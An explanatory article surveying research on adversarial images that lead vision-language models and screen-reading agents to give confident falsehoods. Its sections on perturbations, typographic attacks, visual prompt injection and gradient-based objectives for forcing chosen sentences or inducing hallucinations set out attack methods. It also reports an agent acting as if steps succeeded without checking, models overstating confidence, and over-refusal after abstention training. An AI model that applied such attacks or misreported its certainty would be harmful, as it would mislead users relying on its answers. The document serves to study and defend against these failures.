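# Manipulating images to induce confident falsehoods in multimodal agents

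## How a multimodal model turns a picture into a statement

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok use these models to check news photographs, read documents and compare products. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) changed the pixel values of a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that can cause major birth defects, and asked ChatGPT whether the medicine was safe during pregnancy. ChatGPT said it was safe, although a person would still see Roaccutane in the altered photograph.

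That answer is a confident falsehood, meaning a false statement given without hedging or with a high confidence score. Most studies of manipulated images record whether the answer became wrong, but far fewer record whether the model also stopped showing uncertainty. Either change can happen without the other because a model produces its answer and its signs of uncertainty in different ways.

### From pixels to words

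A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The front end of a vision-language model turns the pixel grid into lists of the same kind.

*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of open models, describes the usual three-part design. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers. A small network, the merger, compresses each two-by-two block of those lists into one visual token. A large language model then reads the visual tokens along with the user's question. *ResVision* (2026), by the AllSpark Team, gives the sizes for a later model, Qwen3.8. Its encoder cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and passes information between them. After merging, each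 visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so 3,072 colour values become a list of 2,048 numbers.

Converting a picture into tokens degrades fine detail. When the AllSpark Team used a simple linear decoder to reconstruct the pixels from the finished tokens, the reconstruction lost most of the variation in any pattern that repeated more often than about every 42 pixels. In one unmanipulated test photograph, the model counted three white stripes on a shoe that had four. It counted four after the team enlarged the whole photograph fourfold.

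The language model can also make errors when the information it needs has reached it from the encoder. In another of the team's tests, a row of small shapes stretched across ten visual tokens. A linear classifier could recover the correct number of shapes from the tokens every time, but the language model got every count wrong once there were more shapes than tokens.

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, Claude reads images in squares of 28 by 28 pixels, so a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes 1,296 visual tokens. Claude first shrinks pictures that exceed a size limit, which can make small print harder to read. Some newer models have no separate encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that replaces the encoder with a single matrix multiplication and leaves the language model to process the image. *How Far Are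 We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) notes that most modern models still build on a pretrained encoder, and this reliance matters for attacks.

The language part writes the answer one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) reduces the whole process to three functions, which encode each input, fuse the results and generate the output. No further function compares the finished sentence with the pixels, so the model can write a fluent, firm sentence even when the visual tokens describe the photograph badly.

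A screen-reading agent is a vision-language model that runs this process in a loop, taking screenshots as input and acting by clicking and typing. In the loop described in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the model requests a screenshot, then outputs an action such as a click at specific pixel coordinates. Software carries out the action and returns a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model requests no more actions. The model may therefore click on the basis of a misreading before anyone has read its description of the screen. It can also request several actions at once and receive a new screenshot only after they are done. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes acts as if a step had succeeded without checking, so it can base later readings on an earlier false one.

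### Four routes to a false statement

In the medicine case, Zhang and colleagues used an adversarial perturbation, a small change to pixel values computed to change what a model perceives. They designed it to make the encoder's output for the Roaccutane photograph resemble its output for a photograph of a prenatal supplement. The language part then received tokens that indicated a supplement and answered accordingly. The attacker does not need access to the language part; *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) assumes access only to the vision encoder.

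A corrupted encoding does not always produce a false answer, though. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) traced 200 photographs through the model layer by layer and found cases where the encoding was corrupted but the answer stayed the same. The language part of the model amplified the corrupted signal for some images and suppressed it for others.

A simpler method, the typographic attack, adds readable text that contradicts the rest of the image, and the model takes the text as evidence. *QuISE* (2026) traces the finding to 2021, when Goh and colleagues showed that a misleading label could override the depicted object in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Developers can't simply train this sensitivity away, because they want models to read text in images. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-VL on tens of millions of samples of such text so that it could handle documents and screens.

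Words in a picture can also be an instruction. A label reading "vitamin C" on a bottle of something else is a false claim, while a line telling the model to report that the bottle contains vitamin C is a visual prompt injection, an instruction placed in an image for the model to obey. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) observes that earlier studies often call visual prompt injections typographic attacks, so a paper's title doesn't reliably show whether the study tested false labels or instructions. Some wording, such as a sticker that says "approved", could work as either.

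Finally, an altered image can disrupt how the model generates text. A model uses a mechanism called attention to weigh the parts of its input, and Jain and colleagues describe inputs that draw attention to themselves and away from the relevant evidence. The model may then invent a scene that matches neither the photograph nor any picture the attacker had in mind. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) includes images that induce such hallucinations and others that force one fixed reply to unrelated questions. In one example the fixed reply was a refusal, so a disrupted answer is not always a confident one.

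Under misperception and typographic attacks, the model still answers sincerely, in the limited sense that its answer follows from what it registered and responds to the user's question. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety fine-tuning and refusal training are irrelevant to their attack, since the model is already behaving as its developers intended. Under prompt injection, the answer instead follows someone else's instruction, regardless of what the visual tokens encode about the scene. Disrupted generation fits neither description well, because there may be no stable reading of the picture for the answer to reflect.

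### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

Studies of adversarial perturbations limit the attacker with a perturbation budget, the most any pixel value may change. A common budget is 8/255, or 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, so a red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each value separately. A photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million values that may all change at once, so even a small budget leaves the attacker a lot of room. Zhang and colleagues needed 32/255 for the medicine photograph because printed text on packaging is hard to override. That budget would let the same red value range from 88 to 152.

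In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients. The gradients show which way to change each pixel value to get closer to the goal, and the attacker takes many small steps while keeping the total change to the image within a fixed limit. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and read the replies. Attacks can also transfer, meaning that an image computed against one model fools another, so an attacker can use white-box access to one model to attack a black-box model.

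Suppose an attacker uses a public encoder to alter 100 photographs, each within a budget of 8/255, and 95 of them fool a model built on that encoder. The attacker then submits the same files to a commercial assistant whose weights are secret, and 40 fool it. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wanted, is 95% in the white-box setting and 40% in the black-box transfer setting.

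An attack is more likely to transfer between models that share parts. *Breaking the weakest link* points out that an image computed against a public encoder threatens any system that uses the same encoder. Success on these older designs doesn't establish whether such images would work equally well on encoder-free models like the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

What counts as success also depends on the attacker's goal. A targeted attack has to produce a particular falsehood, such as a chosen person's name. An untargeted attack only has to eliminate the right answer, so "I can't tell who this is" may count as a success. Untargeted success rates are therefore weak evidence of confident falsehoods.

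### Where doubt can show

A model can express doubt in its wording ("this looks like", "the label is hard to read"). It can give a stated confidence, in words or as a number, when asked. It can also abstain, which means declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient. Anyone with access to the model's workings can compute an internal confidence from its token probabilities or its hidden states (the intermediate numbers inside the network). One simple method averages the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 has an internal confidence of 0.8.

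These signs can differ for the same answer. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two small open models on 100 photographs of food, each with four possible answers, first clean and then degraded by blur, glare, darkness and other faults. One of them, Qwen2-VL, stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Its token probabilities were a better guide to which answers were right. Under strong glare, with 13% of answers wrong, a right answer had a 91% chance of getting a higher token-probability score than a wrong one. For stated confidence the chance was 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the study's other comparisons rest on very few errors, since the model was 99% accurate on clean images.

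Internal confidence is not always the better signal. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies of language models that reached opposite conclusions on this, and finds that which signal performs better can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answers are identical. Internal scores can also be attacked. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, changed the scores by altering images while the answer stayed the same to the last character. This matters for any product with a confidence gate, a rule that accepts an answer only if its score passes a threshold.

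A model's stated confidence may not match even its own written reasoning. In the models covered by *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), stated confidence changed little when the reasoning expressed doubt, so a hesitant paragraph could still end with "90%". *VL-Calibration* (2026) tries to make the number more informative by having the model rate its confidence in its perception of the image and in its reasoning separately, then taking the harmonic mean, which leans towards the lower figure. Ratings of 0.3 for perception and 0.9 for reasoning give an overall confidence of 0.45. This would help with a blurred photograph, but it might not help with a perturbation that the encoder registers as a clear picture of something else.

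### A test for lost uncertainty

To show that manipulating an image turned a model's uncertain answer into a confident one, a study has to ask the same question with and without the manipulation and score both answers for truth and confidence. The invented figures below illustrate why, sorting a model's answers to 100 questions, first with the original images and then under two manipulations.

| Images | Right, unhedged | Wrong, unhedged | Hedged or declined | Accuracy |
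|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 10 | 30 | 60% |
| Manipulation A | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40% |
| Manipulation B | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |

Measuring only accuracy would miss the effect of manipulation B, which eliminated every hedge and quadrupled the number of confident falsehoods without changing accuracy. Manipulation A greatly reduced accuracy but left the amount of hedging unchanged.

Even these totals can hide changes in individual answers. Under A, 20 hedged answers might have become firm falsehoods while 20 right answers became hedged, leaving the hedged total at 30. A careful study therefore tracks each question individually.

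*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) sorts answers by whether they are right and whether their internal confidence is above the median for that model and benchmark. It treats wrong answers with high confidence as the dangerous group. The median works as a threshold within a single set of answers, but a before-and-after comparison needs a fixed threshold. If researchers recomputed the median after the manipulation, about half the answers would count as low-confidence however much the model's confidence had risen.

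Ferdous comes close to this design by asking the same questions about clean and degraded images and scoring both accuracy and confidence. In severe darkness, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, while its stated confidence dropped by 0.029 and its internal confidence by 0.057. The model's failure to become unsure is dangerous, but it had little doubt to lose because it was highly confident from the start, and the multiple-choice format gave it no way to abstain. The medicine experiment scored the verdict but did not measure confidence. An attack can only remove uncertainty that was already there, so the result depends on how readily a model hedges on unaltered images.

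## How often models overstate what they see when nobody is attacking

Researchers can measure how readily a model hedges by asking about an image that doesn't contain the answer. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 questions about images in ten domains, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. They paired each question with the right image, an all-black image, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from another domain. Ten open models, as released by their developers, answered as if the image supported the question in 45.0% to 88.2% of the cases where it did not. When asked where the colon was most prominent in an all-black image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the upper right quadrant.

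The true rates are probably lower. An AI judge classified the answers by reading captions of the images, and people then labelled a sample of 420. The judge caught 96% of the answers that people considered unsupported, but about 40% of the answers it flagged were false alarms.

The rates also depend on the model's size and instructions. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate fell from 45% at 7 billion parameters to 28% at 72 billion. Telling the 7-billion-parameter model to answer directly doubled its rate to 90%. Telling it to abstain when the image was inadequate cut the rate to 7%, but the model then also declined to answer 38% of the questions that came with the right image. Because a model's baseline changes with the prompt, anyone measuring the effect of an attack has to keep the prompt fixed.

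### Why ordinary training does not reward declining

A vision-language model learns from examples that pair an image and a question with a correct answer. The training loss for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that answer. Ahmed and colleagues show that the best model that ignores the image does worse, on average, than the best model that uses it by exactly

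I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V).

Here H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty given both the question and the image. The difference is the information the image adds.

Training puts less pressure on a model to use the image when the answers are easier to predict from the questions. Suppose a training set includes questions about the colour of a fire engine, and the engine is red in 95% of the pictures and yellow in the rest. A model that ignores the picture and gives red a probability of 95% has an average loss of 0.29 bits, compared with zero for a model that reads the picture perfectly. If the colours were evenly split, the lowest possible average loss without the picture would be one bit.

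Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the loss never penalises the model for answering a question about one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers about the image that the question makes most likely. They assume this in their derivation and do not observe it directly, but one of their experiments is consistent with it. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on valid images alone, its rate of unsupported answers rose from 45% to 96%.

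Models can fail to use relevant evidence even when it is present. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurring only the region relevant to a question left next-token probabilities nearly unchanged on 40% to 97% of samples, depending on the model and benchmark. The blur still changed the vision encoders' output. On 83 of these samples, a simple classifier reading that output distinguished blurred images from clean ones 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but the models' top answer token changed on only 2% to 11% of the samples. An unchanged answer can still be right, since the rest of the picture may be enough to infer it. When the researcher blurred the whole picture, only 6% of one model's outputs stayed nearly the same.

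### Training with counterfactual images

Ahmed and colleagues' remedy has two stages. The first trains only the small network between the vision encoder and the language model to match each question with the right images among five candidates. The second pairs each training question with the same four kinds of image as the test. With the right image, the model learns to give the normal answer. With a black image, it learns to reply that the image is blank. With either kind of wrong image, it learns to reply that the image does not show what the question asks about. Only the image differs between the four versions, so the model cannot use the question's wording to decide when to decline.

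Across 15 training runs on the ten models, the rate of unsupported answers fell to between 2.9% and 18.1%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B it fell from 74% to 0.4% on black images and from 24% to 3.5% on images from another domain, averaged over four runs. The rate fell less, from 38% to 24%, on wrong images from the same domain, which can look much like the right ones, as chest X-rays do.

Training also made the models decline more questions about valid images, an error called false abstention. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's false abstention rate was 2.6% before training and ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% afterwards, across four runs that differed only in their random seed. In one run with InternVL3-8B, the rate reached 44%, and accuracy on valid images fell from 53% to 36%. The runs with the fewest unsupported answers tended to have the most false abstentions, so some of the improvement came from a general reluctance to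 answer. Developers can reduce false abstention after training by making the first token of a refusal less likely. In one run, this cut false abstention from 29% to 10% but raised unsupported answers from 6% to 10%.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the counterfactual images. When the team instead taught the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images, 77% of its answers to blank and wrong images were still unsupported. Training with black images but no wrong ones solved the problem only for black images. The first stage alone raised the rate of unsupported answers from 45% to 73%. The paper also proves that a contrast between right and wrong images rules out models that ignore the image, but the proof concerns a different loss from the one used in the first stage. Training on the loss in the proof left the rate near its original level.

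### Fog, blur and noise

Photographs usually lose detail gradually as conditions worsen. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs, drew a red box around one object in each and asked five small models to identify it from four options. Qwen3-VL-2B was right 99% of the time without fog, 74% at a visibility of about 16 metres and 25% at about 4 metres, which is no better than guessing. The table gives the results in the thickest fog (visibility of about 2 metres).

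| Model | Accuracy | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Chose "too unclear to decide" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 25% | 0.81 | 0.90 | 93% | 64% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 24% | 0.68 | 0.93 | 100% | 99% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 29% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31% | 0.84 | 0.61 | 100% | 100% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 25% | 0.38 | none given | 100% | 100% |

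For the accuracy and confidence columns, the models had to name one of four objects, and four of the five guessed with high internal confidence. The last two columns come from separate prompts that let the models decline, and most did so nearly every time. Much of the apparent overconfidence therefore came from requiring an answer. SmolVLM2 is a poor example of caution, though, because it also chose "too unclear to decide" for 96% of the clear photographs.

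The option to decline stopped helping when Fauzan and Surya asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the object in the box was a car. In the thickest fog, the four confident models declined at most 1% of the time. They almost always answered "No", with an average internal confidence of at least 0.92. Asking for a low confidence rating when the image was unclear did not help either. On the four-option task, Qwen3-VL-2B still stated an average confidence of 0.96.

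Many robustness tests would miss this failure. They use a standard set of image corruptions with five levels of severity. Fauzan and Surya estimate that its fog settings correspond to visibility of 55 to 110 metres, a range in which the models' accuracy barely changed.

In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) ran a similar test on GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, three commercial models that their developers have since replaced. They damaged images with blur, random noise or JPEG compression at five levels and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand. In one example, GPT-4V correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. With moderate noise added, it reported nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

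Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often its answers are right. It got worse as the damage increased, because accuracy fell while stated confidence stayed fairly stable. The researchers measured this with expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right, the gap is 30 percentage points. On the harder questions, this error rose with severity for all three models and all three kinds of damage.

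Heavy blur led to refusals more often than noise did. The models were more likely to recognise a blurred image as damaged, whereas they sometimes took a noisy one for a pointillist painting. This is probably because blur removes detail, while noise adds fine texture that a model can interpret as part of the scene, but the study did not test this. GPT-4V refused most often and had the lowest calibration error. Its lower error may partly come from the scoring, since the researchers left refusals out of both accuracy and confidence, so GPT-4V was not scored on some of the worst images.

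A method can detect that an image is poor without detecting the errors it causes. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of computing uncertainty across nine models. On photographs taken by blind people, several methods separated poor images from clean ones well. But when the researchers damaged clean images or reworded their questions, rises in uncertainty were only weakly linked to right answers becoming wrong. Some methods that seemed to detect uncertainty may instead have been responding to the length of the answer.

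### Stated and internal confidence under damage

In the food photographs that Ferdous degraded, the gap between stated and internal confidence also appeared in conditions other than glare. AUROC is the chance that a right answer receives a higher confidence score than a wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the AUROC of internal confidence was above 0.9 in most conditions, while that of stated confidence was often near 0.5. SmolVLM gave a usable stated confidence in only one of five trial attempts. Internal confidence was also unreliable in severe darkness, where its AUROC fell to 0.62 for Qwen2-VL-2B and 0.54 for SmolVLM, neither clearly better than guessing.

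In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) repeated the test with a larger model from the same family. With both models compressed to 4-bit precision, increasing the size from 2 billion to 7 billion parameters raised the AUROC of internal confidence from 0.80 to 0.98, but raised that of stated confidence only from 0.61 to 0.69. Compressing the 2-billion-parameter model lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points but cut the AUROC of its internal confidence from 0.95 to 0.80.

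These differences matter for a confidence gate, which lets a model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold. Ferdous set each model's threshold so that it would answer 90% of clean images, then kept that threshold fixed. Under severe glare, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 44% of the images, all correctly. The compressed 2-billion-parameter model answered 65% of the images and gave wrong answers on 12% of the full set.

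Each condition used only 100 photographs, and the results appear sensitive to the method. The two papers report accuracies of 22% and 60% for the same uncompressed model at the same darkness setting. They differ in how prompts were chosen and in their stated rules for scoring replies that ignored the requested format, which may explain the gap. The order of the two signals can also reverse, as it did for Qwen3-VL-4B in the thickest fog Fauzan and Surya tested.

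Stated confidence may be so unresponsive partly because it depends little on the reasoning that precedes it. The experiments in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* replaced Qwen3-VL-4B's description of the image with a substantially different one and left everything else in place. In about 40% of comparisons, the model's confidence scores barely changed. In another test, the researchers hid more and more of the model's reasoning from it. Confidence fell slightly until they had hidden three-quarters, then rose when they hid the rest.

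Training the model to state better-calibrated confidence made its stated confidence depend less on the image description. Average calibration error fell from 0.43 to 0.12, but replacing the description now made almost no difference to the stated confidence in 82% to 90% of comparisons. A model can become well calibrated by learning how often it gets each type of question right, without checking whether it read a particular image correctly. If that happened here, a misleading image would not necessarily lower the stated confidence. Most of the benchmarks involved mathematical reasoning, so the pattern may differ for ordinary photographs.

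### Questions a picture cannot answer

An image can be clear and still not support the question. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) introduces a benchmark that includes three kinds of unsupported question. Some rest on a false premise, such as the wrong number of elephants. Some ask for a detail that blur, distance or an obstruction makes unreadable. Others ask for a fact that no photograph could settle, such as how two people are related. Each question has a simple version and a compound version, which adds a part the model can answer. The table shows how often models responded appropriately to the simple version, then to the compound one.

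| Model | False premise | Unreadable detail | Unknowable fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63% / 14% | 58% / 48% | 34% / 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% / 38% | 47% / 39% | 39% / 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88% / 40% | 80% / 50% | 52% / 48% |
| InternVL3-2B | 40% / 10% | 27% / 22% | 18% / 12% |
| InternVL3-2B, fine-tuned | 86% / 82% | 88% / 88% | 85% / 93% |

The steepest drops came when a compound question mentioned the false premise in passing. GPT-5 often corrected a wrong detail when the question was only about that detail, but rarely when the question also asked about something else. To be scored as correct, a compound response also had to get the answerable part right, which lowers those scores somewhat. That can't account for most of GPT-5's drop, since its responses to the answerable parts were factually accurate 91% of the time.

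Telling GPT-5 explicitly when to correct a premise or express uncertainty raised its compound score for unreadable details from 48% to 66%, but its score for false premises only from 14% to 18%. Fine-tuning on 1,300 examples helped the small InternVL3 model far more, but lowered its score on fully answerable questions from 77% to 70%. When Kim and colleagues left answerable questions out of the training examples, that score was 38%.

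### How far leading models differ

The commercial models in that benchmark date from 2025. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) compares newer models, but it tests factual recall without images. Its "hallucination rate" in effect measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not fully correct (wrong answers, partial answers and refusals).

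Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time at maximum effort. Its October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% on medium effort, so the rate depends on the effort setting as well as the model.

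A model can have a high guess rate and still answer most questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. About 12% of its answers were wrong, which is more than half of the questions it did not get right. These rates measure how models handle gaps in their knowledge. A model may behave differently when it misreads a picture, because there is no gap to detect.

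### What an attack would have to add

Fauzan and Surya also gave Qwen3-VL-2B a plain grey rectangle and asked it to identify the object in the box. The model stated an average confidence of 0.90. If this model gave a false answer about a manipulated image with 90% confidence, the manipulation might explain the answer but not the confidence. A study of attacks therefore needs to compare manipulated images with images damaged in ordinary ways, as well as with unaltered ones.

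Tests with ordinary image damage can't show the worst an attacker could do, because the damage isn't designed to produce a particular falsehood. Ferdous's 7-billion-parameter model let no errors through its confidence gate under six kinds of damage, but the test did not include images computed to get past the gate. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline when the image did not fit the question, but an altered image can appear to fit. The encoder's representation of the altered Roaccutane photograph resembled that of a prenatal supplement, which fits a question about pregnancy.

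## Laboratory attacks with full access to the model

An attacker with access to a model's weights can calculate which changes to an image will mislead the model. Experiments with these attacks differ mainly in their objective, the quantity the attacker tries to raise or lower by changing pixels. Researchers have tried to make a model produce a chosen sentence, include more invented content in a description, or become uncertain about its next word. None of these objectives directly targets false statements made with high confidence, and the last seems to target low confidence instead.

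### Searching with gradients

The attacker first expresses the objective as a number that depends on the image, such as the probability of a particular false answer. At each step, the attacker runs the model on the current image, computes that number and works backwards through the layers to get the gradient. The attacker then moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that improves the number, pulls back any value that exceeds the perturbation budget, and repeats. The search needs many steps because a gradient is accurate only near the image it was computed for. The standard version is called projected gradient descent.

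Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose each of the three million values in a photograph can raise some score by 0.00001, and the effects add up. Moving every value in the helpful direction raises the score by 30, whereas moving each in a random direction typically changes it by less than 0.02, because the effects mostly cancel. This is why studies compare their attacks with random noise of the same strength.

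A successful search proves that a misleading image exists within the allowed pixel changes, but not that someone without the model's weights could find it. If a search fails, such an image may still exist, since a better search might have found one. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that uses CLIP as its vision encoder. On four sets of questions about images, its accuracy averaged 55% without an attack and 12% after a 100-step search that could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. A more thorough search, which tried several reference answers and then attacked the surviving images again, cut accuracy to zero. The researchers scored only whether answers were right, so some of the wrong ones may have been hedged.

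### Forcing a chosen sentence

To force a particular sentence, the attacker chooses the perturbation δ that maximises

P(y | x + δ, q) = P(y₁ | x + δ, q) × P(y₂ | x + δ, q, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x + δ, q, y₁, …, y_{L−1}),

while keeping every pixel change between −ε and ε. Here x is the original image, x + δ is the altered one, q is the user's question and ε is the perturbation budget. The target sentence y consists of L tokens, y₁ to y_L. Each factor is the probability the model gives to the next target token once it has written the earlier ones.

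Long sentences are harder to force because the probability of the whole target is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token target has a probability of 35%, and a 30-token target only 4%.

Earlier work aimed for a chosen meaning instead of exact words. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, had no access to the weights of the models they attacked. They used an image generator to draw the target text, then altered the original image until a public encoder represented it much like the drawing. In one example, the target was a sketch of a Porsche, and BLIP-2 described the altered image of an avocado-shaped armchair as a pencil drawing of a sports car.

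The researchers scored each reply by its similarity to the target text. For LLaVA, the altered images raised the average score only from 0.39 to 0.40, but it reached 0.54 when they also refined the images by repeatedly querying the model. For BLIP, one of the models used to compute the perturbations, the score rose from 0.45 to 0.76 without queries. An attacker with access to the victim model's own encoder doesn't need perturbations that transfer from other models. With such access, *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* made a model describe a military tank as an ambulance.

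In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025), Xiaosen Wang, Shaokang Wang and colleagues used the gradients of the whole model to force exact wording. Ordinary projected gradient descent failed to do this on LLaVA. Their method, the Vision-language model Manipulation Attack, succeeded with an optimiser that also uses past gradients and a smooth formula that keeps pixel values within the budget. They tested combinations of five prompts, ten images and ten target sentences on four open models (LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL), and about 90% of the attempts succeeded.

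One photograph showed pasta boiling while garlic and tomatoes roasted nearby. When asked for a caption, all four models replied, "Friends gathered around a pizza ready to enjoy a meal together." The caption is plausible and expresses no doubt. Other forced sentences would have alerted a user. For example, when the team asked what in a photograph of a coin jar suggested movement, the models replied with a caption about rainy-day fashion.

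The attacker also decides how certain the answer sounds. In a separate test with 161 questions, the same method made the models refuse at least 88% of the time with pixel changes limited to 4/255. Confident wording in a forced answer is therefore weak evidence of how certain the model is.

The objective raises the token probabilities of a false sentence, so it should also raise an internal confidence score computed from them. But Xiaosen Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the text and did not report those probabilities. A model can produce a target sentence even if each token is only slightly more probable than the alternatives, so the final score could be high or low.

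Their test of false answers comes closer to measuring a change from true answers to false ones. Using 518 images, they asked the models whether an object that was present could be seen. The models wrongly said no in 0.3% to 6.7% of cases before the attack, and in at least 99% after an attack at 4/255. But the yes-or-no format gave the models little room to express doubt, and "No" may be an easy answer to induce. Most of the models that Fauzan and Surya tested in thick fog also answered "No" almost every time.

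The attack can carry over to reworded questions. With one altered image, LLaVA named Vint Cerf as the inventor of the World Wide Web, and as its "father" when the question was reworded. LLaVA also answered that Joe Biden won the 2024 US election, but this example is less convincing because the paper gives no answer for the unaltered image, and an older model might say this without an attack.

Malik and colleagues confirmed that targeted attacks work on LLaVA-1.5, using 25 photographs with three target captions each and searching for 10,000 steps. Success rates approached 100% with the standard encoder, while an encoder pretrained on perturbed images largely resisted the attacks. These results concern older models, but *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) attacked the newer Qwen3-VL-8B at 16/255 to test a defence. Xiaosen Wang and colleagues report that their images transfer poorly between different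 architectures, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on commercial assistants.

### Increasing invented content

Models often describe a photograph accurately for a few sentences and then add things that are not there. In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Yining Wang, Mi Zhang and colleagues (2025) link this to attention sinks, tokens that receive unusually high attention from later tokens. Most sinks carry little meaning, and in LLaVA-1.5's answers up to 73.5% of them were tokens such as punctuation marks and articles.

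The team traced the drift to the examples used to train these models. GPT-4 and a related model wrote many of the sample answers, which tend to describe the picture first and then summarise or speculate. The measured similarity between text and image fell after the first few sentences. Models trained on these examples wrote in the same way, and sinks tended to appear where the similarity dropped.

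Yining Wang's team proposes that the model condenses part of the image and question into the sink token. When generating later tokens, the model then relies on this incomplete summary, neglects the image, and fills in details that would suit the scene. In an unaltered photograph of two men chasing a frisbee, a model added several balls and a parked car. As evidence for the summary, the team found that the hidden states of sink tokens were closer to the input's average hidden state than other tokens' hidden states were. This fits the explanation but does not prove that the summary causes the errors.

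Their attack tries to create more sinks by choosing δ to minimise

L_attn(x + δ, q) + α · L_emb(x + δ, q), where L_emb = max(0, σ − s).

In each round, the attacker picks the token in the model's current answer that looks most like a potential sink. L_attn is low when later tokens give that token most of their attention. The variable s is the similarity between that token's hidden state and the average hidden state of the image and question, and L_emb falls to zero once s reaches a chosen level, σ. The number α sets the weight of the second term. As before, x is the image, q is the question, and the budget limits δ. The formula contains no target sentence, so the attacker cannot choose what the model will invent.

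The researchers asked four open models to describe images in detail, and GPT-4 compared each sentence with a reference description. The table shows the percentage of sentences with invented content. Each range covers three attack strengths, from 2/255 to 8/255.

| Model | Unaltered image | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 63% | 60–63% | 65–68% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 60% | 57–59% | 60–65% |
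| MiniGPT-4 | 58% | 59–63% | 61–65% |
| Shikra | 53% | 52–56% | 56–58% |

More than half of the sentences contained errors before any attack, and the attack added at most about 6 percentage points. It generally did slightly more harm than random noise. One level of random noise raised InstructBLIP's share of invented words by 5.3 points, compared with 5.9 for the best attack. The transfer results are also uneven. Images computed against LLaVA-1.5 raised Shikra's sentence error rate by 10.9 points, more than twice the best result from images computed against Shikra itself. Differences of a few points may therefore partly reflect measurement noise.

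The researchers also tested two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with images computed to attack open models. The share of invented words rose by 3.4 and 5.3 percentage points. On short factual questions about images, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 60% to 52% under the strongest direct attack.

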